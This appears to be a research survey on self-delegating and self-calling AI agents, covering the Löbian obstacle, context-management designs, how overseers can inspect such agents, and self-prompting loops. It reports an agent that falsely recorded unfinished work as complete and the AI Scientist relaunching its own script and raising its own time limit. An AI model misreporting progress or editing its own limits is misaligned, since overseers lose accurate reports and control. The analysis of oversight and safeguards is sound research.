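One can write down a theory that includes the forbidden axiom and so asserts its own soundness, but the theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a story to show what goes wrong.

In what Fallenstein and Soares call the *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts that version's proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

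An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that its successor's reasoning is sound, so it can't justify a delay and presses the button at once. Because the obstacle protects the agent here, any way around it has to let an agent trust a successor enough to start it, but not so much that the agent leaves everything to that successor.

### Successors that an agent can't predict

The obstacle wouldn't arise if the agent could list everything its successor was going to do, because it could then look for a separate proof about each action and would never need a general statement about the successor's proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that an agent can't do this for a more intelligent successor, because if it could work out the successor's choice in every situation, it would already be as clever as the successor.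 They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers might verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has to come up with strategies that nobody foresaw.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the *Vingean principle* after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. Fallenstein and Soares gave the name *Vingean reflection* to reliable reasoning about such successors. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In their paper on Vingean reflection, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual theory of expected utility doesn't respect the principle, and that proofs are the best available formal model of an agent that does. A proof can cover all of a successor's actions at once by starting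 from the rule that produces them. In a chain of language model calls, a successor can be unpredictable without being smarter, because it may receive tool results that its predecessor never saw.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it acts on faces this problem even if it never builds a successor. Its future self is one more piece of its environment, with no privileged connection to its present self. Keeping its own goals until tomorrow is therefore the same problem as building another agent that shares them, which they call *robust delegation*. This is almost literally true of a self-calling language model, because it can continue its own work or brief a different agent only by leaving text.

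Robust delegation resembles hiring someone to act on your behalf, except that the first agent decides exactly what the second will be like, and the second may be far more capable. The arrangement can fail even if the second agent isn't malicious, because a first agent that can't specify exactly what it wants will have trouble guaranteeing that a powerful successor helps.

### Ways round the obstacle

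The chain of four calls ends because each theory proves the soundness of a weaker one. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories, $T_0, T_1, T_2, \ldots$, that prove only true statements, and in which each theory proves that the next is sound for statements of a restricted kind. These are statements that a condition a computer can check holds at every step, such as "up to step $\ell$, the agent has contacted nobody". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total discounted reward can also take this form if a computer can calculate the rewards and discounts exactly. An agent whose goals take this form can use the sequence to justify any number of rewrites. Even so, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a later MIRI workshop, says that the solutions known by then handled both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox but were "by no means satisfactory".

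*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes forbidding the successor to act and using it only as an assistant that proves theorems. The first agent then judges each conclusion as it arrives, which is easier than certifying in advance every judgement the successor might make. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean putting the code that controls its actions off limits, so that its reasoning can improve but that code can't.

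According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that combine knowledge and belief and avoid Löb's theorem. Any such logic has to give up self-referential sentences, the principle that what the agent knows is true, or one of the Löb conditions. Dropping axiom 4, which is one of those conditions, would mean that an agent could know something without knowing that it knew it.

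*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives every mathematical sentence a probability, rather than waiting for a proof, and revises these probabilities day by day as it works out more. They act as market prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited sum. If its underlying proof system is consistent, a logical inductor learns to expect that the system won't produce a contradiction within any specified period, even though, by Gödel's theorem, the system can't prove its own consistency.

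A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, starts from a natural way of expressing this trust:

$$P_{\text{now}}(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

If the reasoner learns that it will later be more than 90% sure of $\varphi$, it should be at least about 90% sure now. This can't hold for every sentence. Let $\varphi$ be "my later probability for this sentence will be below 90%". On learning that the later probability will be above 90%, the reasoner can see at once that $\varphi$ is false. The theorem that does hold blurs the threshold:

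$$\mathbb{E}_n\left[\mathbb{1}(\varphi)\cdot \text{Ind}_\delta(P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p)\right] \gtrsim p\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\left[\text{Ind}_\delta(P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p)\right]$$

Here $n$ is today, $f(n)$ is a later day, and $\mathbb{1}(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it's false. The function $\text{Ind}_\delta$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 over a small range $\delta$ instead of jumping at $p$. The reasoner therefore never learns exactly which side of $p$ its later belief is on, so the paradoxical sentence causes no problem.

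This gives self-trust without inconsistency, but only in the long run, and the known bounds on how long that takes are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could ruin all of an inductor's beliefs on the 23rd day and it would still count as a logical inductor. An agent that had to choose its successor on that day would have no protection. A logical inductor also makes no decisions, and its self-trust covers the accuracy of its later beliefs, which doesn't rule out a successor with accurate beliefs and the wrong goals.

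In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider tiling for agents that make decisions by maximising expected utility. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They define an agent as trusting its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. They study *updateless* agents, which choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew what situation they would face.

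If such an agent chooses its whole policy at once and its utility depends only on its outward behavior, a short proof shows that self-modification never brings a gain. For any policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same behavior without it. But the agent then makes every decision in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later one.

An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and wipes its memory of the first choice. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it's 80% sure that it chooses red on the other occasion, red is worth \$4 on average and green \$2, so it presses red. An agent with this weakness has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assumption and then prove that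 the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though all it knows about its later action is that the same decision rule will produce it. This result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least in theory.

The theorem covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation and don't force any further modification. It therefore excludes chains in which each successor rewrites the next. The theorem also requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it. They call their results sketches and conjecture that a modified form of logical induction would support a more realistic theorem.

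### Do real agents need proofs?

Working agents don't prove that their successors are safe, so an obstacle to proof might seem irrelevant to them. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, selects successors by benchmark score.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that real agents are unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs. But they expect self-improving agents to use some formal logic when they need very high confidence in a property of a successor's code, much as engineers already do for software such as autopilots. They also think similar problems will appear in agents that don't use proofs. One system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle was still subject to the procrastination paradox, in almost the same form. This doesn't contradict Armstrong, because the paradox requires only that an agent trust its successor's reasoning too much.

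Hibbard makes a different objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A proof about the world depends on assumptions about how likely different environments are and whether the agent's memory is reliable. Since those assumptions are arbitrary, he argues, the proof is no more reliable than an ordinary statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares agree that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical environment, but defend it for reasoning about source code. That defence applies better to a scaffold, which is source code, than to the weights of the model inside it.

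A reader's comment on *seeking collaborators*, a post about the tiling research, suggests avoiding full self-modification. If some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system beneath it becomes very capable, it may be easier to argue that the system will have the desired properties. Most self-calling language models already have fixed weights and a fixed scaffold, so a check in the scaffold stays in place whether or not the agent approves of it, provided that the agent can't edit the scaffold. But the agent writes its own next input, so that input isn't protected in the same way.

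## Agents that write their own next context

Some working agents write most, but not all, of their next input. *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ends every call with a new memory and an action. Its next input contains that memory, the result of the action and the user's original task, which the agent can't change. Nothing else from earlier calls is carried over. The agent is close to a pure chain, except that its actions also affect the outside world.

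### A new memory at every step

Let $q$ be the task, $m_t$ the memory that call $t$ receives and $o_t$ the latest observation, such as the output of a command. The call produces an action $a_t$ and a new memory $m_{t+1}$:

$$f(q \oplus m_t \oplus o_t) = (a_t,\, m_{t+1})$$

The scaffold carries out $a_t$, collects the result $o_{t+1}$, and starts the next call. In Continuous Context Management (CCM), the weights and the scaffold stay fixed, so the memory plays the same role as the policy name in Everitt and colleagues' formal agent.

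The scaffold copies the task $q$ word for word into every input, and the agent can't delete it. In the complaint sorter, the third call's input would have included "Don't contact anyone" however badly the second call had summarized. Nobody has to decide beforehand which sentences count as rules, because every input includes the whole task.

The protection covers only what the user wrote at the start. An instruction that the user adds halfway, or a warning in a file, arrives as an observation. It appears in one input and is then lost unless the agent copies it into memory. The prompt for an online shopping experiment even includes the instruction "Never write instructions, labels, or generic filler in memory."

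Hoy and colleagues first tried the design on four models with no extra training, using the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. They compared it with an agent that kept its full history:

| Model | Solved with full history | Solved with CCM | Cost per task, full history | Cost per task, CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.7% | 31.5% | \$0.47 | \$0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 40.4% | \$0.83 | \$1.09 |
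| GLM-5 | 34.8% | 29.2% | \$0.52 | \$0.12 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 64.0% | \$0.30 | \$0.62 |

CCM cut the total input by 76% to 84%, and no memory was longer than 1,403 tokens. It saved money only with GLM-5. The other providers charge much less for text that repeats the start of an earlier prompt, which favours an agent that only appends to its context. Three of the four models also solved fewer tasks, and all four took more turns than they did with a full history. The agents probably lost details of their earlier work. They can't have forgotten the goal, because the task was in every input.

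### Training an agent to use its memory

To close the gap, Hoy and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with two signals. One comes from GRPO, a standard method. The model attempts each task eight times, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely, including choices about what to remember and what to do. But a score at the end of an attempt gives little information about any single action.

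The other signal comes from a frozen copy of the untrained model, which sees the full history. The copy doesn't act. It only reports how probable it finds each token $a$ of the action that the trained model chose from memory:

$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta_0}(a \mid \text{full history}) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid \text{memory})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the frozen copy. Training reinforces the token with a weight of $\sigma(5\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the trained model gives it 0.3, the weight is about 0.996, and if the probabilities are swapped, it is about 0.004. The model therefore learns to act from its short memory as it would if it could see the whole record.

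On WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that meets several conditions, the combination worked well. These are the shares of 128 tasks that each agent completed exactly, at its best point in training:

| Agent | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| CCM, untrained | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CCM with GRPO | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| CCM with both signals | 86.7% | 77.3% |
| Full history with GRPO | 81.3% | 82.8% |

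Choosing the best point in training inflates every trained agent's score, and the results weren't stable. The larger model trained with both signals fell from 77.3% to 57.8% over the last 20 training steps. With only the frozen copy's signal and no GRPO, one model solved none of the tasks and the other solved one.

With GRPO alone, the agents mostly copied their old memory forward. The smaller model changed its memory on only 13% of turns. In one run, it had already opened the page of the right shirt, but its memory still recorded that it had not searched. It selected the colour repeatedly, then bought the shirt without choosing a size. With both signals, the smaller model updated its memory on every turn.

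On Endless Terminals, a second set of 300 command-line tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B solved 63 tasks with CCM and 61 with its full history. Hoy and colleagues suggest that the scores were close because an agent that forgets something can look at the files again. After training, the full-history agent solved 35.3% of the tasks and the best CCM agent solved 32.0%.

A protected goal doesn't prevent an agent from recording false progress. In one of these tasks, the agent had to create a folder, a script and a log. It created only the folder, then recorded in memory that the script and log were also finished and declared the task complete. Its instructions had told it to record only work that an earlier observation confirmed. The next call had the right objective but a false account of what remained to be done.

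### Choosing when to cut

A CCM agent has to rewrite its memory at every step. Other designs let the agent decide when to edit its context and how much to remove. Zhang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory as Action*, built MemAct, in which each past action and its result form a numbered record. The agent can name a set $I$ of records to delete and write a note in their place:

$$H_{t+1} = \{z_i \in H_t : \text{id}_i \notin I\} \oplus \text{note}$$

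Here $H_t$ is the history and $z_i$ is a record numbered $\text{id}_i$. The agent can delete its own earlier notes but not the user's question, which isn't a record.

On tasks that combine several research questions, a trained MemAct model with 14 billion parameters answered 59.1% of the questions. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that kept everything in its context, answered 53.1% and used about twice as many tokens. Choosing when to edit contributed little to this advantage. A version that had to edit every five turns scored 58.2%, although the gap between the two versions widened to 2.7 points on the longest tasks. MemAct keeps no copy of what it deletes, so the agent can't look back at a detail that later turns out to matter.

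Timing made a larger difference in Traverse, a web-search agent by Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026), in *Traverse*. After each use of a tool, the scaffold reports how much of the context is left. When the agent decides that a line of search has stalled, it writes a memory $m_{k+1}$, and the scaffold wipes the rest. The next segment starts from the original question $q$ and that memory:

$$c_{k+1} = q \oplus m_{k+1}$$

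On 185 hard search questions, this agent averaged 65.2% correct, against 55.0% when the scaffold compacted automatically at 90% of the limit. Its median first reset came at 67,500 tokens, compared with 231,400 for automatic compaction. It also searched for almost twice as many turns, so part of the gain may come from the extra searching.

Training can easily destroy an agent's habit of resetting. When Ma and colleagues rewarded every segment of a search based on its final answer, the agent delayed its resets and then almost stopped making them, and accuracy fell from 60.4% before training to 51.7%. They call this "Seal Collapse". Giving each search equal weight, however many segments it had, instead made the agent reset earlier and earlier and repeat the same searches. Accuracy rose above its starting point only when they trained on the last segment alone.

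*CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models two tools and one paragraph of guidance, with no additional training. One tool replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The other replaces everything between the system prompt and a point the model chooses, including the user's earlier messages, with a summary the model writes. CCM and Traverse restore the user's words automatically, but in *CTXAgent* they last only if the model keeps or restates them. The guidance tells the model that it must preserve facts from the user and standing instructions.

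The models used this freedom differently. In sessions of just over 100 turns, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra 6 compacted regularly, usually at 50,000 to 80,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 compacted in one session out of three, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never did. With Opus 5.5, CTXAgent matched the task success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and cost 34% less than Claude Code's cheapest tested setting. With Sol, it cost 16% more than Codex because Sol wrote long summaries. One 212-turn session cost \$26.29 with CTXAgent, compared with \$12.14 with Codex.

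Busch and colleagues also put rules in the sessions, such as ending every reply with a particular line. Six of the seven models followed them in more than 99% of replies in the 100-turn sessions, though rates on harder tasks ranged from 80% to 99%. Such a rule applies to every reply, so the agent's latest replies serve as reminders of it. Agents get no such reminders of a rule like "Don't contact anyone" until it matters, and they do lose rules like that when they summarize.

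An agent can also move text out of its context without destroying it. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (Xu, Li and Zhang, 2026) introduces VISTA, a system in which the agent archives blocks of text, keeps a short label for each, and can reload the exact text later. A list in the agent's context shows the size and age of every block and the remaining space. With Gemini-3-Flash on one benchmark of long office-style tasks, VISTA solved 38 of 75 tasks, compared with 17 for a standard agent.

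Xu and colleagues prove why recovery matters. Suppose an agent has read $N$ records of $k$ bits each, its context holds $B$ bits, and it learns only afterwards which record it must reproduce. If it can't reload anything, then

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] \leq \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}$$

For 100 records of 1,000 bits and a context of 10,000 bits, the limit is about 10%. An agent with an archive always succeeds if the labels and the requested record fit in its context. The proof assumes that something tells the agent which record to fetch. Nothing tells an agent to fetch a rule it has forgotten, so an agent about to email Dana has no reason to search its archive for a sentence that forbids the email.

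### Calls that return an answer

A sub-call avoids some of this pressure because it runs in its own context and returns only an answer. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies this idea to prompts too long for a model to read. The scaffold stores the user's whole prompt as a variable in a Python session. The main model at first receives only facts about the prompt, such as its length and a short opening extract. It then writes code that picks out slices of the prompt and calls a model on each, in a loop if necessary. The code stores the results in further variables, and the main model receives only a short extract of what the code prints.

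The main tests used GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. One task asks about pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens, which fits easily into GPT-5's context. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could work on the text with code but make no sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls and 76.0 with three. On questions about 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens, the version with one level of sub-calls answered 91.3% correctly, compared with 70.5% for an agent that compacted its context as it read. The version without sub-calls still answered 88.0% correctly, so most of the benefit on this task came from keeping the documents outside the context.

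Deeper recursion can also hurt performance. On questions about code repositories, Qwen3-Coder fell from 66.0% with no sub-calls to 44.0% with three levels. The model often made syntax errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that sub-calls that wrote their own code repeated these errors at deeper levels.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce self-calling to two commands, *call* and *return*. With the complaint sorter's task, a run could go like this:

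1. The main context holds the task. The model writes a call that contains a question, such as whether Dana's message is about billing, delivery or something else.
2. The scaffold suspends the main context and opens a new one that holds only the question. Together they form a stack, and the model sees only the top context.
3. The model works on the question, perhaps making further calls, and then writes a return that contains the answer.
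4. The scaffold discards the top context, adds the answer to the one below and lets the model continue there.

Two measures describe the memory this takes. *Global space* is the total length of all the contexts in the stack. *Local space* is the length of the longest one, and only this has to fit into the model. If $n$ is the length of the input and the local space is proportional to some $S(n) \geq n$, then a recursive model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a time exponential in $S(n)$:

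$$\mathsf{TIME}\left(2^{O(S(n))}\right) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}\left(O(S(n))\right)$$

$\mathsf{RM}$ stands for the problems that recursive models can solve within that local space, and $O(\cdot)$ hides constant factors. In one proof, a recursive model imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The symbol at position $i$ after step $t$ depends on a few facts about the machine after step $t-1$, and a sub-call can find each of those facts in the same way. A context therefore needs to hold the input, a position and a step number, and even the number one billion takes only 30 binary digits.

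Keeping each context small makes the stack deeper and the run longer. The stack may grow as deep as the number of steps the model imitates. The model may also work out the same answers repeatedly unless the scaffold saves them.

An agent that keeps rewriting a single context of length $S(n)$ can also run for exponentially many steps, but it has to fit everything it remembers into that context. Yang and colleagues prove that such an agent can solve only problems that need about $S(n)$ memory or less, which computer scientists believe is a smaller set than recursive agents can solve. They also show that recursion loses this advantage if the stack has a fixed maximum depth, so the theorem doesn't explain the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured with one to three levels of recursion. A more elaborate scaffold can't do better than recursion without a fixed depth limit in the same local space,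 but the proof treats tools as fixed functions, so it doesn't cover a file that the agent can rewrite.

Two experiments test whether models can learn to work this way. In one, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles by fixing one variable and calling itself on what remained. It reached 98% on easy puzzles, 95% on medium ones and 64% on hard ones, which it had never trained on. GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained for the task, scored 48.8% on the hard puzzles, about the same as guessing.

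The other experiment gives a fairer comparison because every method used the same small model and the same training examples. The model had to reproduce a complete proof of who wins from a position in Go on a four-by-four board. On proofs longer than those in training, the recursive method succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for PENCIL's method of erasing finished work and 1.0% for writing everything into one growing context.

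Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. A model that sees the whole record can learn a shortcut, such as copying an earlier value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. The shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes. A sub-call can't learn the shortcut because it never sees that text.

Their argument works only if the right answer to a subproblem depends on nothing but the subproblem's description, which isn't true when there are standing rules. The question about Dana's message contains nothing about contacting customers, so a sub-call with an email tool might write to her. The caller can reject a bad answer but can't unsend an email. One variant of the recursive model puts the user's original prompt at the top of every sub-call, which gives the same protection as CCM. Yang and colleagues used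 this variant in the logic puzzles so that every sub-call had the overall problem in its context.

### What an overseer can read

| Design | What the agent writes for the next call | What it can't remove |
|---|---|---|
| CCM | A new memory at every step | The original task |
| Traverse | A memory at each reset | The original question |
| MemAct | A note and a list of deletions | The original question |
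| CTXAgent | A summary or one-line notes | The system prompt |
| Recursive model | A question for a sub-call | The original prompt, if the scaffold adds it to every call |

An overseer has the least to read with CCM, because each new input contains only one short text by the agent. The other two parts come from the user and the environment. The scaffold can keep a full log even though the agent never sees it, and comparing the memory with that log would have revealed that the script and log file didn't exist. This check has to happen before the scaffold carries out the action, because the agent outputs the memory and the action together. In command-line tasks, the overseer also needs to look at the files, which carry information between calls outside the memory.

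When the agent edits its context only occasionally, the overseer has to work out what each edit removed. VISTA makes this easier because its scaffold logs the raw transcript, and each label in the context includes a checksum, a short code for checking whether the archived text has changed.

At any moment, a recursive model's stack holds the chain of questions that led from the user's task to the current call. An overseer can compare each question with the context that produced it and see where a rule was left out. But finished sub-calls leave the stack, so the scaffold has to log them separately, and there may be too many to read. Software can check some of them instead. In the Go experiment, all three methods named the right winner at least 96% of the time. When Yang and colleagues also replayed each proof and checked every move and returned answer, the recursive model passed 96.9% of the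 time, but the model with one growing context passed only 81.6%, a difference that the final answers alone did not reveal.

Zhang and colleagues' agents are the hardest to follow. Their main model writes a program, a few lines of which can start thousands of sub-calls whose results are stored in variables that nobody has read. An overseer can inspect the program before it runs, but it may select its slices of text only while running. Zhang and colleagues describe guardrails for such systems as "highly underexplored" and warn that the cost of sub-calls can rise sharply. Because the agent's own code launches the sub-calls, any limit on their number has to be in the function that the code uses to make them.

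## Who starts the next call: self-prompting loops and a script that relaunched itself

Some agents start sub-calls from their own code, but most rely on the scaffold to start their calls. BabyAGI and AutoGPT, the first popular agents to write their own tasks, ran inside a simple loop that kept starting the next call until something interrupted it.

### BabyAGI and AutoGPT

Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI in 2023. As Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?*, it is a Python script that uses OpenAI's models to create, order and carry out tasks towards a user's objective. The script repeats four steps:

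1. It takes the first task off a list.
2. It calls a model to carry out the task and stores the result in a database that later calls can search.
3. It calls a model to propose new tasks. According to KDnuggets' *Baby AGI* (2023), this call receives the objective, the task just finished, its result and the current list.
4. It calls a model to put the whole list in order of priority.

The model wrote and ranked its own tasks, but the script started the calls by returning to step 1. The script also supplied the objective each time, so the agent couldn't lose it the way the complaint sorter lost its rule.

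AutoGPT, also from 2023, had the model choose its next command instead of adding to a list. LangChain, a library for building agents, includes a version that runs in a Python `while True` loop, which repeats until something breaks it. On each pass, the loop sends the model its goals and the message history, and the model returns the next command.

Both agents became known for getting stuck in loops. In BabyAGI, step 3 is probably part of the reason. The call that proposes new tasks receives the remaining tasks and the latest result, but no list of everything the agent has finished, so it can easily propose an old task again. The list can also grow faster than the agent completes tasks. If every finished task leads to three new ones, a list that starts with one task has 201 after 100 rounds.

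Later agents have also repeated themselves on very simple tasks. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o. In one run, an agent asked to calculate an average profit from a file had the right number within a few turns, then repeated the calculation until it reached the ten-turn limit. Several models behaved similarly. Yu and colleagues blame the design of the loop, which keeps no record of the task's state, so the model has to work out from the conversation whether it has finished. They propose a supervising program that tracks the state and can force the agent to stop.

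AutoGPT users could step in earlier. By default, the agent asks for authorization before it acts, which makes the user part of the launcher. A "continuous mode" removes this step, but AutoGPT's developers advise against it in the official guide, warning that it "may cause your AI to run forever". A user can still end the program by pressing Ctrl+C, but must first notice that something is wrong.

### A script that started itself

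In August 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI and its academic partners released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. A coding assistant called Aider uses a language model to edit `experiment.py`, and a separate program, the runner, executes that file. If the experiment fails or takes too long, the runner passes the error back to Aider for a fix, up to four times.

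*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the model added a system call, a command to the operating system, that launched the experiment file again. The number of Python processes grew out of control until a person intervened. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduce the code change in *AI Finds A Way*. The change used Python's `os.system`, which normally waits for whatever it starts to finish, so each copy would stay open while the next one ran, and every launch would add another process.

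The new processes were copies of only the experiment. They contained no language model, goal or memory, and the model's own calls didn't multiply. But the script was now launching processes outside the runner's control, and the runner could count its own repair attempts while missing every copy. Ending the first script wouldn't necessarily have ended the copies either, because a process can keep running after the one that started it has stopped.

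In other runs, when experiments exceeded the time limit, the model tried to extend it instead of making the code faster. Dharna and colleagues show one edit that raised the limit from two hours to four. Another run saved a copy of the experiment's progress at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

The 2024 paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated the generated code from the rest of the computer. It recommends running the system in a container, an isolated environment for software, with limits on storage and no internet access except to a database of scientific papers. Container software can also limit the number of processes, which is the limit most relevant to the relaunch.

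Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the AI Scientist's developers, describe the setting as a "controlled sandbox", and the developers' account in that paper says the script crashed. The 2024 paper is probably the better guide, since the researchers wrote it soon after the event and had no reason to understate their precautions. They also saw a benefit in the lack of guardrails, because they had forgotten to create a folder for the results of one kind of experiment, and the AI Scientist found and fixed the mistake in every run that produced a paper.

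Later research systems block the same behaviour in different ways. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that scans generated code before running it, rejects any that calls `os.system` or similar commands, and cuts off the network before the experiment starts. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes an agent that may set its own time limit, up to a fixed ceiling. An agent that needs four hours can ask for them openly, and the software checks whether that exceeds the ceiling.

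### A drive to persist or a coding shortcut?

Some readers saw the relaunch as an early case of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz argued this in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* (2024), summarizing the incidents as "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself."

In a comment on that post, the blogger nostalgebraist examined the released code and reached a different conclusion. The prompt stated that after each change "we will run the command", followed by the command that starts the experiment, and required in capital letters that the proposed change use this command format. A model could easily take this to mean that its change should run the command. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the time limit was inside the experiment file that the model had been asked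 to edit, and nothing in the released prompts prohibited changing it. The model hadn't touched the runner, which was in another file. Some of this is reconstruction, because the screenshots matched none of the released logs and the time-limit edit seemed to come from an earlier version of the code.

The programmer Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, had a simpler explanation. Aider shows a model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is a timeout, removing the time limit is an obvious fix.

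The evidence favours the shortcut as the explanation for the relaunch. Copying the experiment file would do nothing to keep the agent running, and it made the experiment less likely to finish. The time-limit edits are harder to judge, because more time did help with the task. A model might make the same edit to gain resources or to clear an error message. One way to tell these motives apart, which Sakana's researchers weren't testing, would be to state the limit as a rule, enforce it in a file outside the assignment, and see whether the model still tried to change it.

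Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post compared the model to a junior engineer who raises a time limit to get a failing test to pass, and added that the reason hardly matters if the constraint is gone. The fix under either reading is to move the limit out of the code that the agent edits.

In March 2026 *Nature* published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a paper by Lu, Lu and colleagues on the original system and a newer version that writes its own starting code. With the organizers' consent, the researchers submitted three papers written by the newer version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

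The newer version, AI Scientist v2, stops each experiment after an hour. It works in four stages. The first ends when a basic prototype runs, the second when results are stable on at least two datasets, and the last two when their computing budget runs out. It still runs generated code without pausing for a person to read it. Sakana warns users in its repository about "spawning of unintended processes", according to the course notes *AI Scientist v2*.

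### Agents that arrange their own next run

By 2026, developers were deliberately letting agents restart themselves. Alberduris, in *RLM, recursion, or just a pause mechanism for Agents?*, describes a small plug-in that lets Claude Code send itself a message. It relies on a *Stop hook*, a program that Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes a turn:

1. During its turn, the agent calls a short script with a message about what to try next, and the script saves the message in a temporary file.
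2. The agent writes its final reply and requests no more tools, which would normally end the run.
3. The Stop hook looks for the file. If it finds one, it blocks the stop and gives the message to the agent.
4. The agent begins a new turn. If it leaves no message this time, the hook lets it stop.

The agent writes the input and the hook starts the call. The new turn runs in the same session, so the person's original request is still in the context unless compaction removes it. The fixed-prompt coding loop, by contrast, restarts the agent with an empty context. Alberduris calls the plug-in more of a toy than a useful tool and warns that, with nobody correcting the agent, its messages to itself can increase drift as easily as reduce it. The message also arrives as feedback from the software, not from the user, and Alberduris suspects that the model gives it less weight as a result.

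j3ssie's *pi-loop*, an extension for the coding agent Pi, gives the agent less control. The user writes a prompt, such as a request to check whether a project's tests have passed, and the agent decides when to run it again. If the agent ends its reply with the line `NEXT: 20m`, the extension sets a timer for 20 minutes. When the time is up and the agent is idle, the extension sends the user's prompt again. The line `LOOP: done` ends the loop. The user can also pause or stop it at any time.

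A *pi-loop* user can keep a default prompt in a file, which the extension rereads before every run. A person can therefore change the instructions partway through a job by editing the file. An agent with permission to edit the same folder could do the same, and would then be writing its own next input.

In *Scientist World* (2026), a research agent ends each turn by writing its decision to a file called `action.yaml`. The system reads the file, checks any job the agent requested, counts it against a budget and schedules it. If the request is malformed, the system returns it to the agent to rewrite. The agent never launches these jobs itself, so each one can be overseen before it runs.

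### Limits that the agent can't edit

A run can end when the agent judges that it has finished, a person steps in, or the run reaches a limit. An agent that judges for itself can stop too late or too early. The agents that Yu and colleagues tested carried on after finding the answer. *pi-loop* can remind the agent of the control lines in each prompt, but j3ssie leaves this off by default because some models take `LOOP: done` too literally and end the loop after one run.

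Limits in the launcher don't depend on this judgement:

| System | Limit |
|---|---|
| AutoGPT | An optional maximum number of runs in continuous mode |
| AI Scientist, original version | Two hours per experiment and four repair attempts |
| *AutoResearchClaw* | Five to ten minutes per experiment by default, and 8 GB of memory |
| Self-message plug-in | 200 messages in a row by default |
| *pi-loop* | Seven days by default, and an optional number of runs |
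| *Scientist World* | A budget for the jobs an agent submits |

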